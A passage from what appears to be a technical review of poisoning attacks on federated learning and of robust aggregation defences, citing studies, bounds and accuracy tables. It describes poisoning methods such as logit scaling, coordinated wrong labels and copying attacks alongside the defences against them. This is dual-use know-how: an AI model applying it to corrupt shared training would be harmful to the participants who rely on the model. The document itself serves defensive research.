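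These experiments cover only attacks on general accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor did succeed at the rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, but against a server with no defence. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues limited each participant's influence with differential privacy, which combines a bound on updates with random noise, the backdoor became weaker but the model also became less accurate on its main task.

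Mouri and colleagues reply to the cost argument by saying that attackers who don't have to communicate don't need a central command system, which could fail or give them away. Ordinary malware could infect phones through malicious apps or corrupted updates, and each phone could then act alone. Doing without a command system removes one cost, but the attacker still has to infect the phones, get past their security and keep up with changes to the app. Mouri and colleagues cite 20% as the share of clients that a successful attack typically needs, which is 200,000 phones in a system with a million. Other researchers propose using fake clients, which are cheap to create in large numbers. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service can keep fake clients out, so the percentage of clients an attacker can control depends partly on how well the service checks them.

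Researchers haven't settled on a lower figure since. Dao and colleagues set out to test attacks under practical conditions, yet they assume the attacker controls 10% of all clients. Their largest group of clients is the 660,120 users in a sentiment-analysis dataset, so the attacker would need to control about 66,000 accounts.

### A few institutions

If the clients are ten hospitals, one malicious hospital is already 10% of the group, and it takes part in every round, so random selection offers no protection. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) point out in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* that with a central server, it doesn't matter which client the attacker controls, because an unfiltered update affects the whole network in one round.

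Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical when the clients are institutions, because institutions sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside one for a long time. Mouri and colleagues agree that a coordinated attack on several institutions is unrealistic. Shejwalkar and colleagues did test data poisoning by an institution's users, such as a bank's customers, and found no effect even with the plain mean. This held whether the malicious users were spread across the institutions or concentrated in a few.

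Their argument implies that an attack is less likely, but not that it is less harmful. A million phones almost certainly include some that are compromised, though probably only a tiny share. With ten hospitals, there is a good chance that none is compromised. If each hospital independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromised hospital would be about 10%, and one is enough to control the model under the plain mean. Robust rules are also less effective in a small group because they have fewer updates to compare. Krum needs at least five clients to guard against one attacker, and with only two clients no rule can identify the honest one. However, the server can identify each hospital and exclude one that it catches, which is harder with anonymous phones.

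No researcher on either side of this dispute points to a real poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. Mouri and colleagues' attack on a keyboard app is hypothetical, and the precedents they cite are ordinary malware campaigns that didn't involve federated learning. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because such an attack could be hard to notice. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, and secure aggregation hides the update that planted it. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that an attack on general accuracy could also go unnoticed, because a company whose model reaches 80% can't know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

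## Does sharing predictions instead of parameters limit the damage?

When clients share predictions, the server can reject anything that isn't a valid list of probabilities, so a malicious client can't send arbitrarily large numbers as it can under parameter averaging. Roux and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) measured how much harm malicious clients can still do within these limits. They give two reasons to expect less harm than under parameter averaging.

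### Why an attacker has less room

Sharing predictions limits the damage partly because no probability can exceed 1. Suppose nine honest clients each give a photograph raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, which correspond to probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If a tenth client gives fox a probability of 1, the mean probabilities become 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, and cat still has a clear lead.

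More generally, let α be the share of clients that are malicious, and suppose they all choose the same wrong class. The correct class stays ahead in the overall mean if the honest clients' average probability for it exceeds their average for the wrong class by more than

α / (1 − α)

The ratio of malicious to honest clients is 0.11 when 10% of the clients are malicious and 0.82 when 45% are. A small group can therefore change the answer only for images that the honest clients find difficult, while a group close to half can change it for all but the clearest images.

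The protection disappears if clients send raw scores, as they do in Li and Wang's FedMD. In the example, a tenth client that sends scores of 0, 0 and 100 moves the mean scores to 3.6, 1.8 and 10, which gives the fox a probability of 0.998. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) describes an attack that scales up scores in this way and tests it on the MNIST digits. The paper's defence estimates honest clients' scores and weights each client by how far its scores are from that estimate. A server could also restore the limit by converting every client's scores into probabilities before averaging them.

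The other reason is that malicious clients can't write the server's parameters directly. They can only change the targets on which the server trains its model. Let Y_H be the honest clients' average prediction for an image and Y_B the malicious clients' average. The server trains on

(1 − α)·Y_H + α·Y_B

which differs from the honest average by α·(Y_B − Y_H). With the usual losses, the gradient is linear in the target, so this difference carries over to the gradient in proportion:

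‖gradient on honest targets − gradient on actual targets‖ ≤ C·α·‖Y_H − Y_B‖ ≤ √2·C·α

The √2 is the greatest distance between two lists of probabilities, which occurs when each list gives a probability of 1 to a different class. C reflects how strongly the outputs of the server's model respond to small changes in its parameters. It depends on those parameters and the public images, but not on what the clients send. With 20 clients, one malicious client can shift the gradient by at most 0.07·C, and nine can shift it by at most 0.64·C.

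Roux and colleagues use this to prove that training on the poisoned targets brings the server's model close to a point where the loss on the honest targets is nearly flat. The result is limited because they give no value for C, which could be large in a deep network, and because a model at a flat point of the loss may still be inaccurate.

### Random labels and coordinated ones

To measure the effect on accuracy, Roux and colleagues simulated 20 clients over ten rounds. They divided the private data evenly, so that every client had data of the same kind, and ran each experiment with two random seeds. Their main dataset was CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The 90,000 public images also came from CINIC-10.

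The first attacks tested were simple. Under parameter averaging, the model collapsed when 10% of the clients were malicious and sent random noise instead of parameters. Under prediction exchange, malicious clients agreed on a random label for each public image. Accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9%, even when nine of the 20 clients (45%) were malicious.

The two attacks are hard to compare because random noise is not equivalent to random labels. Also, neither server had a defence, and a rule such as norm bounding would have limited the noise. But when both servers take the plain mean, parameter averaging can't be safer than prediction exchange against the same attackers. Roux and colleagues point out that an attacker can train on false predictions and send the resulting update, so every attack on prediction exchange has a counterpart under parameter averaging.

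They then designed two attacks specifically for prediction exchange. In both, the malicious clients see the honest clients' predictions first and put all their probability on one wrong class. The loss maximisation attack uses the class that the honest clients consider least likely. The class prior attack uses the class that least resembles the one the honest clients predict. With nine malicious clients, accuracy on CINIC-10 fell to 54.6% under the loss maximisation attack and 45.9% under the class prior attack.

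Random labels probably do less harm than consistent wrong ones because they form no pattern. If nine clients label each cat photograph at random, every wrong class receives an average of about 4.5% of the probability on cats, and the server's model can still learn to recognize cats. If they choose the same wrong class for every cat, that class receives at least 45% each time, and the model can learn to label cats as that class.

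The class prior attack also requires knowing which classes resemble each other. Roux and colleagues got this information from a pretrained model, which they concede is unrealistic, and they regard the result as an upper limit on the attack. Their server also retrains its model from scratch in every round, because inaccurate predictions in the early rounds otherwise did lasting damage to the model. Retraining may help against attacks too, since a bad round can then affect later ones only through the clients' models.

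### Reducing the weight of outliers

The coordinate-wise median works for parameters, but for predictions it can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. If three clients send (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), the medians are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. Roux and colleagues exclude it for this reason, although a server could rescale the result. One alternative is the geometric median, the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the clients' lists.

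*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) filters the predictions instead. For each public image, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most. Malicious clients that stay fairly close to the honest ones have to push the same way to move the average, which increases the spread in that direction. The server discards the quarter of the predictions that lie furthest out, finds the direction again and repeats until half remain. Cronus can therefore tolerate malicious clients only while they are a minority. It also discards honest predictions when nobody is attacking, and Roux and colleagues note that it performs poorly then.

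Cronus and the geometric median both treat each image separately and ignore what clients did before. Roux and colleagues designed a defence called ExpGuard that uses a client's predictions on all the public images and remembers its past behaviour. In each round, the server gives every client an outlier score and updates its weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−outlier score)

In each round, the server scores every client, gives less weight to those with high scores, and takes the weighted mean of the predictions. In the most successful version, the score measures how far out a client's predictions lie in the direction in which predictions vary most. Cronus also uses this direction, but it discards outlying predictions instead of reducing the client's weight. Suppose all clients start with equal weight, and the 11 honest ones score 0.2 in every round while the nine malicious ones score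 1.0. The malicious clients' share of the total weight falls from 45% to 27% after one round, 14% after two and 1.5% after five.

The table shows mean accuracy on CINIC-10 with nine malicious clients. Standard deviations were at most 1.7 points, except against the class prior attack, where they reached 5.2 for the geometric median and 3.3 for Cronus. When all 20 clients were honest and aggregation used a plain mean, mean accuracy was 80.2%.

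| Attack | Plain mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Loss maximisation | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| Class prior | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

ExpGuard nearly removed the effect of the class prior attack. Cronus did worse than the geometric median against all three attacks. Roux and colleagues suspect that Cronus's rule for discarding predictions is the cause, because ExpGuard uses the same direction of spread and does well. ExpGuard adds little computation, taking about 32 seconds in total over ten rounds for CIFAR-100.

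ExpGuard works only if malicious predictions stand out, so Roux and colleagues also tested attackers who stay within the range of the honest predictions. These attacks are weaker but harder to detect. With ExpGuard, they reduced accuracy on CINIC-10 to 73.3% and 72.9%. On CIFAR-100, where honest training gave 66.8%, they reduced it to 49.3% and 46.4%, compared with 57.2% and 62.1% under the undisguised attacks. A plain mean did slightly better than ExpGuard against the disguised attacks. Roux and colleagues still prefer ExpGuard, because a server operator doesn't know which attack to expect and accuracy in the worst case is much lower with the plain mean.

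The CIFAR-100 results come from an artificial setting in which the public images were also the clients' private training images. Roux and colleagues tried two other public collections, but the models performed poorly with both, probably because the images were too different. Sharing predictions therefore depends on suitable public data, even when every client is honest.

### Clients with different data

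Roux and colleagues deliberately left out heterogeneous data, which cause problems even without attackers. Honest clients' predictions disagree when their data differ. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) finds that a model's outputs on public images reflect the mix of classes in its private training data closely enough for a curious server to estimate that mix. An outlier score might therefore penalise an honest client with unusual data. The wider range of honest predictions would also let disguised attackers deviate further without being flagged. *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus* proposes an alternative to a fixed outlier rule, which adjusts each collaborator's weight until the group agrees on how to label the public data.

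Tests of prediction attacks on heterogeneous data date mainly from 2024. In one of them, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, divided CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, unevenly among 50 clients. Malicious clients replaced their predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives the average accuracy of the clients' models:

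| Malicious clients | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.71 | 52.53 |
| 10% | 70.81 | 48.99 |
| 20% | 65.64 | 44.94 |
| 30% | 59.90 | 40.72 |

Accuracy fell steadily, without the sudden collapse that Roux and colleagues saw under parameter averaging. But it fell by far more than the 3.3 points lost to random labels on CINIC-10 with 45% malicious clients. Heterogeneous data may not be the main reason. The clients in this experiment exchanged outputs on their own private data, and the server had no model to train on a public set. The malicious clients also sent values that weren't valid probabilities. Ten random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to about five on average, so a malicious client could have as much influence as several honest ones. The server could have removed this advantage by rescaling each list to add up to 1.

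Tang, Wu and colleagues also varied how unevenly they divided the data, testing a related method called FedCache on SVHN with 20% malicious clients. Their own attack, which rearranges a client's probabilities so that a wrong class ranks first, lowered accuracy by 10.2 points with the most uneven split and by 7.8 and 8.3 points with the other two. These results don't show a clear trend.

*Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) describes a stronger version of the same logits poisoning attack, with larger drops in accuracy on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and SVHN. It measured accuracy separately for victims and attackers because an average over all clients can hide the effect on the honest ones.

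### Federated Mutual Learning under attack

Federated Mutual Learning uses predictions only inside each client, and the client sends parameters to the server. The shared model therefore has the same weakness as in FedAvg.

The personal models are better protected. Each one stays with its client, and the server never overwrites it, so a poisoned shared model can influence it only as a teacher. Roux and colleagues' argument can be adapted to this case. In the personal model's loss, the correct labels have weight α and the copy's predictions have weight 1 − α. (This α is the setting in Federated Mutual Learning and no longer the share of malicious clients.) Replacing a good copy with a poisoned one changes the personal model's gradient, at a given point in training, by at most

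√2·C·(1 − α)

At α = 0.5 this is 0.71·C, slightly more than the limit for nine malicious clients out of 20 under prediction exchange. Adding honest clients doesn't lower the 0.71·C limit, because one malicious client can take over the whole teacher.

The client's own labels provide the rest of the protection. When α is above one half, they keep the correct class ahead in the training target, however bad the teacher is. The copy also trains on the client's labelled data in every round, so it may partly recover before it does much harm, depending on how badly the attacker has damaged it. The most exposed client is a weak one that relies heavily on the shared model to improve.

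An honest client's copy of the model still learns from the client's own labels, but a malicious client doesn't have to train its copy at all. Shen and colleagues' claim that a badly trained model has little effect on other clients' models therefore doesn't extend to malicious clients.

This is reasoning from how the method works, since no one appears to have published a direct test. The closest evidence comes from Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *HYDRA-FL*, who attacked two methods in which clients learn from an averaged model. In one of these, FedNTD, each client trains a single model that starts from the averaged parameters. While it trains, it also imitates the averaged model's predictions for the classes other than the correct one. Khan and colleagues used heterogeneous data and attacks on general accuracy:

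| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedNTD, no attack | FedAvg, attacked | FedNTD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.12 | 93.03 | 74.48 | 58.09 |
| CIFAR-10, most uneven | 44.69 | 46.94 | 31.27 | 21.72 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 54.67 | 56.95 | 35.67 | 32.61 |
| CIFAR-10, less uneven | 70.57 | 71.79 | 48.27 | 52.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.17 | 29.10 | 12.92 | 13.92 |

Imitating the averaged model helped in all five settings when there was no attack, but under attack it made the result worse in three of them, by up to 16 points on MNIST. The attack also did more damage as Khan and colleagues gave more weight to imitation. The other method, MOON, brings the clients' internal features closer to those of the averaged model. Under attack, it did worse than FedAvg in every setting, by 0.4 to 5.2 points.

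Khan and colleagues call this attack amplification and argue that it affects any method that aligns clients with a shared model. Their formal argument is weak because it assumes what it should prove, that imitating a poisoned model increases the loss. The exceptions in the table also show that amplification doesn't always occur. Their remedy reduces the weight of imitation at the network's output and adds some imitation at an earlier layer. It raised FedNTD's accuracy under attack to 76.67% on MNIST, but only to 25.15% on the most uneven CIFAR-10 split, where it was still below FedAvg.

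Other researchers use distillation as a defence. *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2025) uses it against backdoors, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as a way to keep useful knowledge while removing malicious input. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Khan and colleagues' results, because the effect of distillation depends on the teacher. The honest majority dilutes malicious predictions when a server learns from many clients, but distillation can spread the damage when clients learn from a model that an attacker has already poisoned.

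FedNTD's clients have no personal model to fall back on, so its losses may overstate the danger to the personal models in Federated Mutual Learning. An experimenter could test this directly by making one of Shen and colleagues' five clients malicious and measuring the other four clients' personal models at several values of α.

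## Can the server tell a weak honest client from a malicious one?

Suppose five hospitals send the server the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. The median is 1 and the mean is 1.8. If the fifth hospital is an attacker, the honest hospitals all sent 1, and the median is right. If the fifth hospital is honest and is the only one that treats a rare disease, the honest average is 1.8, and the median ignores its value.

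The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so a rule that uses only those numbers must give the same answer in both. The safest answer is 1.4, which is wrong by 0.4 in either case. Any other answer is wrong by more in one of them.

An honest client's update can stand out because its data are unusual or because they are poor. Tsai and colleagues' test scores could not distinguish these two causes, even when nobody was attacking. If some clients may be malicious, an attack is a third possible cause.

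### The error that no rule can avoid

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved a lower bound for this problem in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They measure heterogeneity by ζ², the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean honest gradient. If a share δ of the clients may be malicious, for any training method there is a group of clients on which the final squared gradient norm is at least of order δ·ζ².

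The five values show where this comes from. Suppose a share δ of the clients sends updates at a distance D from everyone else's. The honest mean is either the majority's value or a point δD away from it, depending on whether the minority is honest. Any answer is therefore wrong by at least δD/2 in one of the cases. If everyone is honest, ζ² = δ(1 − δ)D², so the squared error is at least

(δD/2)² = δ·ζ² / (4(1 − δ))

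With δ = 0.2 and D = 4, ζ² is 2.56 and the squared error is 0.16, or 0.4². Longer training doesn't reduce this error, and neither do more clients if δ and ζ² stay the same.

Karimireddy and colleagues found one way around the theorem. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, all the honest gradients shrink to zero at the same parameters. The honest updates then agree more and more as training goes on, and an attacker stands out. They prove that training can then reach the exact optimum if the malicious share is small enough. This doesn't work when two clients need different answers to the same input, because no single model can fit both, however large it is.

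### Why fewer than half can be too many

The classical limit on the malicious share is one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that the limit is lower when clients' data differ in a particular way. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B:

average of ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖ḡ‖²

Here g_i is honest client i's gradient and ḡ is the mean of the honest clients' gradients. G limits how much the clients can disagree at the best parameters, where ḡ is zero. B limits how fast that disagreement can grow as the parameters move away from the best ones.

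A fixed limit such as ζ² fails even in simple problems. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, two clients fit a single parameter θ and have gradients θ and 0. The mean gradient is θ/2, and the average squared distance from it is θ²/4, which grows without bound as θ grows. The new measure covers this case with G = 0 and B = 1.

Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee anything once the malicious share reaches

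1 / (2 + B²)

This is 1/2 when B² is 0, 1/3 when B² is 1, 1/4 when B² is 2 and 1/10 when B² is 8.

Suppose there are eight hospitals. Two honest ones treat a rare disease, and their data strongly favour one value for some parameter. Four honest ones have no cases, so their data fit almost any value. Two malicious ones pretend to treat the disease and push just as strongly for a very different value. The hospitals with a preference are split two against two, and the server can't know which pair is honest. The attackers are only a quarter of the group, but they only have to match the honest clients whose data are relevant to that parameter.

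The formula gives the same limit. If the two honest specialists have gradient g and the other four honest clients have gradient 0, the honest mean is g/3 and the average squared distance from it is 2g²/9. That is twice the squared mean, so B² = 2 and the limit is a quarter.

Below the limit, some error still remains. With f malicious clients out of n, and a bowl-shaped loss whose curvature is at least μ, the final loss can exceed the best possible one by at least

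(1 / 8μ) · G² · f / (n − (2 + B²)·f)

With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the last fraction is 0.125 when B² is 0, 0.25 when B² is 4, and 1 when B² is 7.

Existing rules have weaker guarantees than this. Allouah and colleagues' proof for a robust rule requires κB² < 1, where κ is the worst-case ratio that Bareilles and colleagues calculated for Krum and Multi-Krum. With 10 malicious clients in 100, the lowest possible ratio is 0.125, so the proof could hold for B² below 8. The upper bound on Multi-Krum's ratio is 2.62, so the proof covers it only for B² below about 0.38.

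Allouah and colleagues also tested the limit experimentally on the MNIST digits. Each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers reversed the sign of their updates. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even though the server first mixed similar updates together to make these methods more robust. Earlier theory could not explain why they failed so far below one half.

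### What robust rules cost honest clients

Robust rules can do harm even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. When every client had a similar mix of digits, all the rules they tested scored above 97%. The first column of the table shows the results when the mix differed between clients. In the second column, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and all copied the same honest client's update.

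| Rule | No attackers | Copying attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.75 ± 0.02 | 92.73 ± 0.32 |
| Krum | 89.90 ± 4.75 | 37.33 ± 6.78 |
| Median | 80.36 ± 0.05 | 64.27 ± 3.70 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 ± 0.84 | 78.93 ± 9.27 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 ± 0.06 | 91.53 ± 0.06 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the scores in the first column are low because the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. A model with this fault can still score 80%, presumably because the rare digits were rare in the test data too.

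No filter can detect the copying attack from the updates in a round, because every malicious update is identical to an honest one. The attack makes one client's data count six times. This shifts the mean only a little, but with Krum or the median, the copied client's update may determine the result.

Centred clipping did nearly as well as the mean. The server starts from a guess v of the honest mean. If an update is further than τ from v, the server moves it towards v until the distance is τ, and then it averages all the updates. With v = 1 and τ = 2, the fifth hospital's 5 counts as 3, and the result is 1.4. The method limits an unusual client's influence but still counts its update. However, τ has to suit the spread of the honest updates, which the server doesn't know.

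Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, studied more generally how robust rules perform without attackers. They proved lower bounds on the error and found a tension between robustness to malicious clients and accuracy when there are none.

*FLARE* (2025) warns that robust rules can penalise honest clients with unique data because their updates look like anomalies. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists a damaged reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments among the possible consequences for a client that the server wrongly flags. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* that skewed honest updates can also help attackers avoid detection, because many defences accept whichever updates lie close together.

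### When the plain mean is the better defence

The limits above assume attackers who may send anything, but some attackers can do much less. A user who marks spam as ordinary mail corrupts the labels, but the client's software still trains on them and reports the result normally. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers of this kind.

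Their argument compares two distances. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest mean, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that mean. If a share δ of the clients is poisoned, they can shift the plain mean by at most δA. A robust rule can be off by up to ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and on δ, because it may discard or shrink honest updates. After long training, the remaining squared gradient is of order

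- δ²A² for the mean
- ρ²ξ² for a robust rule

Peng and colleagues also proved that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below order δ²·min(A², ξ²). So when A is at most a constant multiple of ξ, the mean's error is order-optimal, meaning that no such method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster.

A is bounded when only the labels are corrupt. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for one example is, for each class, the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. A wrong label changes this difference, which always lies between −1 and 1, but not the input, so the same upper limit applies to the gradients of poisoned and honest clients. When each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client holds, ξ is close to this limit, and A can't be much larger than ξ. But if the clients have similar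 data, ξ is small and A can be many times larger, so the argument for the mean fails.

Robust rules also get worse as the poisoned share grows. The trimmed mean's guarantee has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 at δ = 0.1 and 6.3 at δ = 0.3. These are upper limits with the constants left out, so they don't prove that the mean will do better on a given dataset.

Peng and colleagues' experiments used ten clients, one of them poisoned. It changed each MNIST label b to 9 − b, for some or all of its examples. Two of the robust rules are new here. FABA drops the updates furthest from the mean, and LFighter groups the updates and discards small, dense groups. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network:

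| How uneven the data are | Labels changed | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | All | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| Very | None | 94.07 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 | 91.34 |
| Very | All | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| Extremely | None | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
| Extremely | 60% | 93.56 | 90.39 | 86.01 | 83.99 | 77.08 |
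| Extremely | All | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

With extremely uneven data, the mean was the best rule however many labels the client changed, because it discarded no honest clients and so started higher. When the client changed all the labels, though, the mean lost 9.5 points, more than LFighter (5.2) or the trimmed mean (7.5).

The "very uneven" rows show how narrow the conditions are. When the poisoned client changed all its labels, LFighter beat the mean by 11 points. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread between runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

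In another set of experiments, each client held all the examples of one digit, and the mean again did best. This test is somewhat unfair to the robust rules, because even a perfect filter would have left the model without correct examples of the poisoned client's digit.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks with no server, where clients average directly with their neighbours. The error of robust rules depends on which clients are connected, while the weighted mean's does not. With sufficiently heterogeneous data, the weighted mean can have lower error than the robust rules when, for example, the share of poisoned clients is higher among some honest client's neighbours than in the whole network.

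None of this protects the mean against an attacker who can send anything, because A is then unlimited. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that even under robust rules, Byzantine clients can do more harm to a model's performance on new data than clients that only poison their data. Kairouz and colleagues had no formal result of this kind in 2019, when they conjectured in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning.

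Anyone running a server that relies on the mean therefore needs a reason to think that attackers can change only the labels. An institution might have one if its customers supply the data but it controls the training software. The operator of a phone app has less reason, because attackers may be able to alter the app.

### Remedies that use only the updates

One remedy is to mix the updates before applying a robust rule. In bucketing, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, the server randomly divides the clients into groups of s, averages the updates in each group and applies the rule to the averages. The averages differ less than the original updates, with a mean squared distance about 1/s as large. But one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. If 2 of 20 clients are malicious and s is 2, up to 2 of the 10 averages are bad, so the malicious share can double from 10%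 to 20%.

With groups of two and no attackers, the median's accuracy rose from 80.36% to 95.59%. Under the copying attack, the geometric median's accuracy rose from 78.93% to 91.17%, but Krum reached only 53.15%.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that bucketing has no worst-case guarantee, because random groups sometimes put similar clients together, and averaging them then reduces the differences very little. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the paper's experiments, this came closer to the honest average than bucketing did.

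Mixing doesn't help the fifth hospital, though. With f = 1, nearest-neighbour mixing replaces its 5 with 2, the average of 5, 1, 1 and 1. The other four values stay at 1, so the median is still 1. Mixing works best when many honest clients vary in different ways.

The server can also adjust how much distant updates count. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that shortening long updates to a fixed length helps against some attacks but can make others worse. They instead propose a limit that adapts to the updates.

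Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, argue that centred clipping gives biased results when there are many outliers, because each outlier keeps some pull. They use a truncated-quadratic loss. In its simplest form, the server chooses the value x that minimises

Σ min((x − v_i)², τ²)

where v_i is client i's update. Beyond the distance τ, an update adds a constant and no longer pulls at all. For the five hospitals, τ = 2 gives 1 and τ = 5 gives 1.8. Wang and colleagues prove that their rule has an error of the best possible order with heterogeneous data, and it needs only an estimate of the number of malicious clients. But the choice of τ still decides whether the fifth hospital counts.

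Clustering also leaves the server to decide which updates to trust. The simplest methods divide the updates into two groups and trust the larger one. Zhang and colleagues point out in *EnCAgg* that this discards honest clients when nobody is attacking and fails when attackers are in the majority. When a method allows more groups, honest updates may be scattered while coordinated malicious ones form a tight group.

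### Remedies that use outside information

A server can do better if it has information besides the current updates, such as a small set of data that it trusts. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FLTrust, in which the server computes its own update from such data and gives each client a trust score based on how closely the client's update points in the same direction.

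*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) also uses trusted data at the server. Its method needs only the server and one client to be honest, so it can work when most clients are malicious, which no rule can guarantee from the updates alone.

Trusted data help an unusual client only if they cover what makes it unusual. If the server has no cases of the rare disease, the fifth hospital's update may look as irrelevant as an attacker's. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that a server can't always get representative data and keeping data similar to the clients' own raises privacy concerns.

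Xiao and colleagues' own method turns suspicious updates towards a reference direction instead of rejecting them. Let g be a client's update, r the reference and φ the angle between them. In the basic version, the new update is

(1 − λ)·g + λ·(‖g‖ / ‖r‖)·r, with λ = c·(1 − cos φ)

where c is a setting between 0 and 1. At c = 0.5, an update that agrees with the reference stays as it is. One at a right angle to it becomes an even mixture of the two, and one in the opposite direction gives way to the reference entirely. The version for malicious clients takes r from trusted data and also rescales the updates. An honest specialist would thus keep part of its influence, but so would an attacker who stays at a moderate angle.

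A few clients known to be honest can also provide the reference. In *EnCAgg*, by Zhang and colleagues, the server reduces every update to the two dimensions in which the updates vary most, then uses the distances between known honest clients to decide how close two updates must be to be grouped together. A second model then generates artificial updates at the edge of the honest group to connect it to honest clients just outside, which the server would otherwise drop. *EnCAgg* assumes that malicious updates differ more from honest ones than honest ones do from each other. A hospital that is unlike all the others breaks this assumption, and the artificial updates may not connect it to the group.

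Client history is a third source of evidence. FoolsGold, an older method reviewed in *SRFed* (Lu, 2026), weights clients by how similar their past updates are. It assumes that attackers with a shared goal send more similar updates than honest clients do. This favours unusual clients, but it can't catch an attacker who works alone. *FLARE* gives each client a reputation based on several aspects of its behaviour over time.

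A client's past updates help most when the client is merely noisy, because random errors cancel out over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore use a running average of each client's gradients, but they note that averaging doesn't remove the differences between clients' data. The rare-disease hospital stands out in every round, so a longer record could make it look more suspicious. The server also has to see the same clients repeatedly and recognise them, which is easy with hospitals but not with phones that take part only once.

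A client's personal model could keep some of what a defence removes from the shared model, but the other clients would still not benefit from it.

### Does privacy rule these methods out?

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server, but nearly all the methods above, in their usual form, need the individual updates to find a median, measure an angle, form clusters or keep a record of each client. Lu makes this objection to existing robust rules in general.

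Cryptography can partly solve this problem. In Lu's system, SRFed, clients encrypt their models so that the server can compute how far each layer extends in the direction of the same layer in the shared model, but can't read the parameters. The server then clusters the clients by these numbers. Lu reports good results with heterogeneous data and less computation than earlier encrypted defences. But reducing a layer to one number discards most of the information about it, so an honest update and a malicious one could look the same.

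Bucketing is easier to combine with secure aggregation because the server needs only each group's average, and the protocol could run separately within each group. But small groups would hide their members less well, and with larger groups, malicious updates would affect a larger share of the averages.

Computing the plain mean requires only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server can use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from it. If attackers can corrupt only labels and the data are extremely uneven across clients, the server doesn't give up a better defence by doing this. However, secure aggregation would also hide a client that had stopped following the protocol and was sending arbitrary updates.

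## Does a strong client gain by joining?

A strong client can help the others only if it joins, and it has little reason to join if the shared model works less well for it than its own model. Most experiments can't show whether the shared model is worse for a strong client, because they report a single accuracy across all clients' data.

Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, looked at individual participants. They trained a next-word model on a month of posts by 80,000 Reddit users and compared it with a model trained on each user's posts alone, testing both on that user's most recent posts. They also divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients. The table shows the share of participants for whom the shared model was worse than their own:

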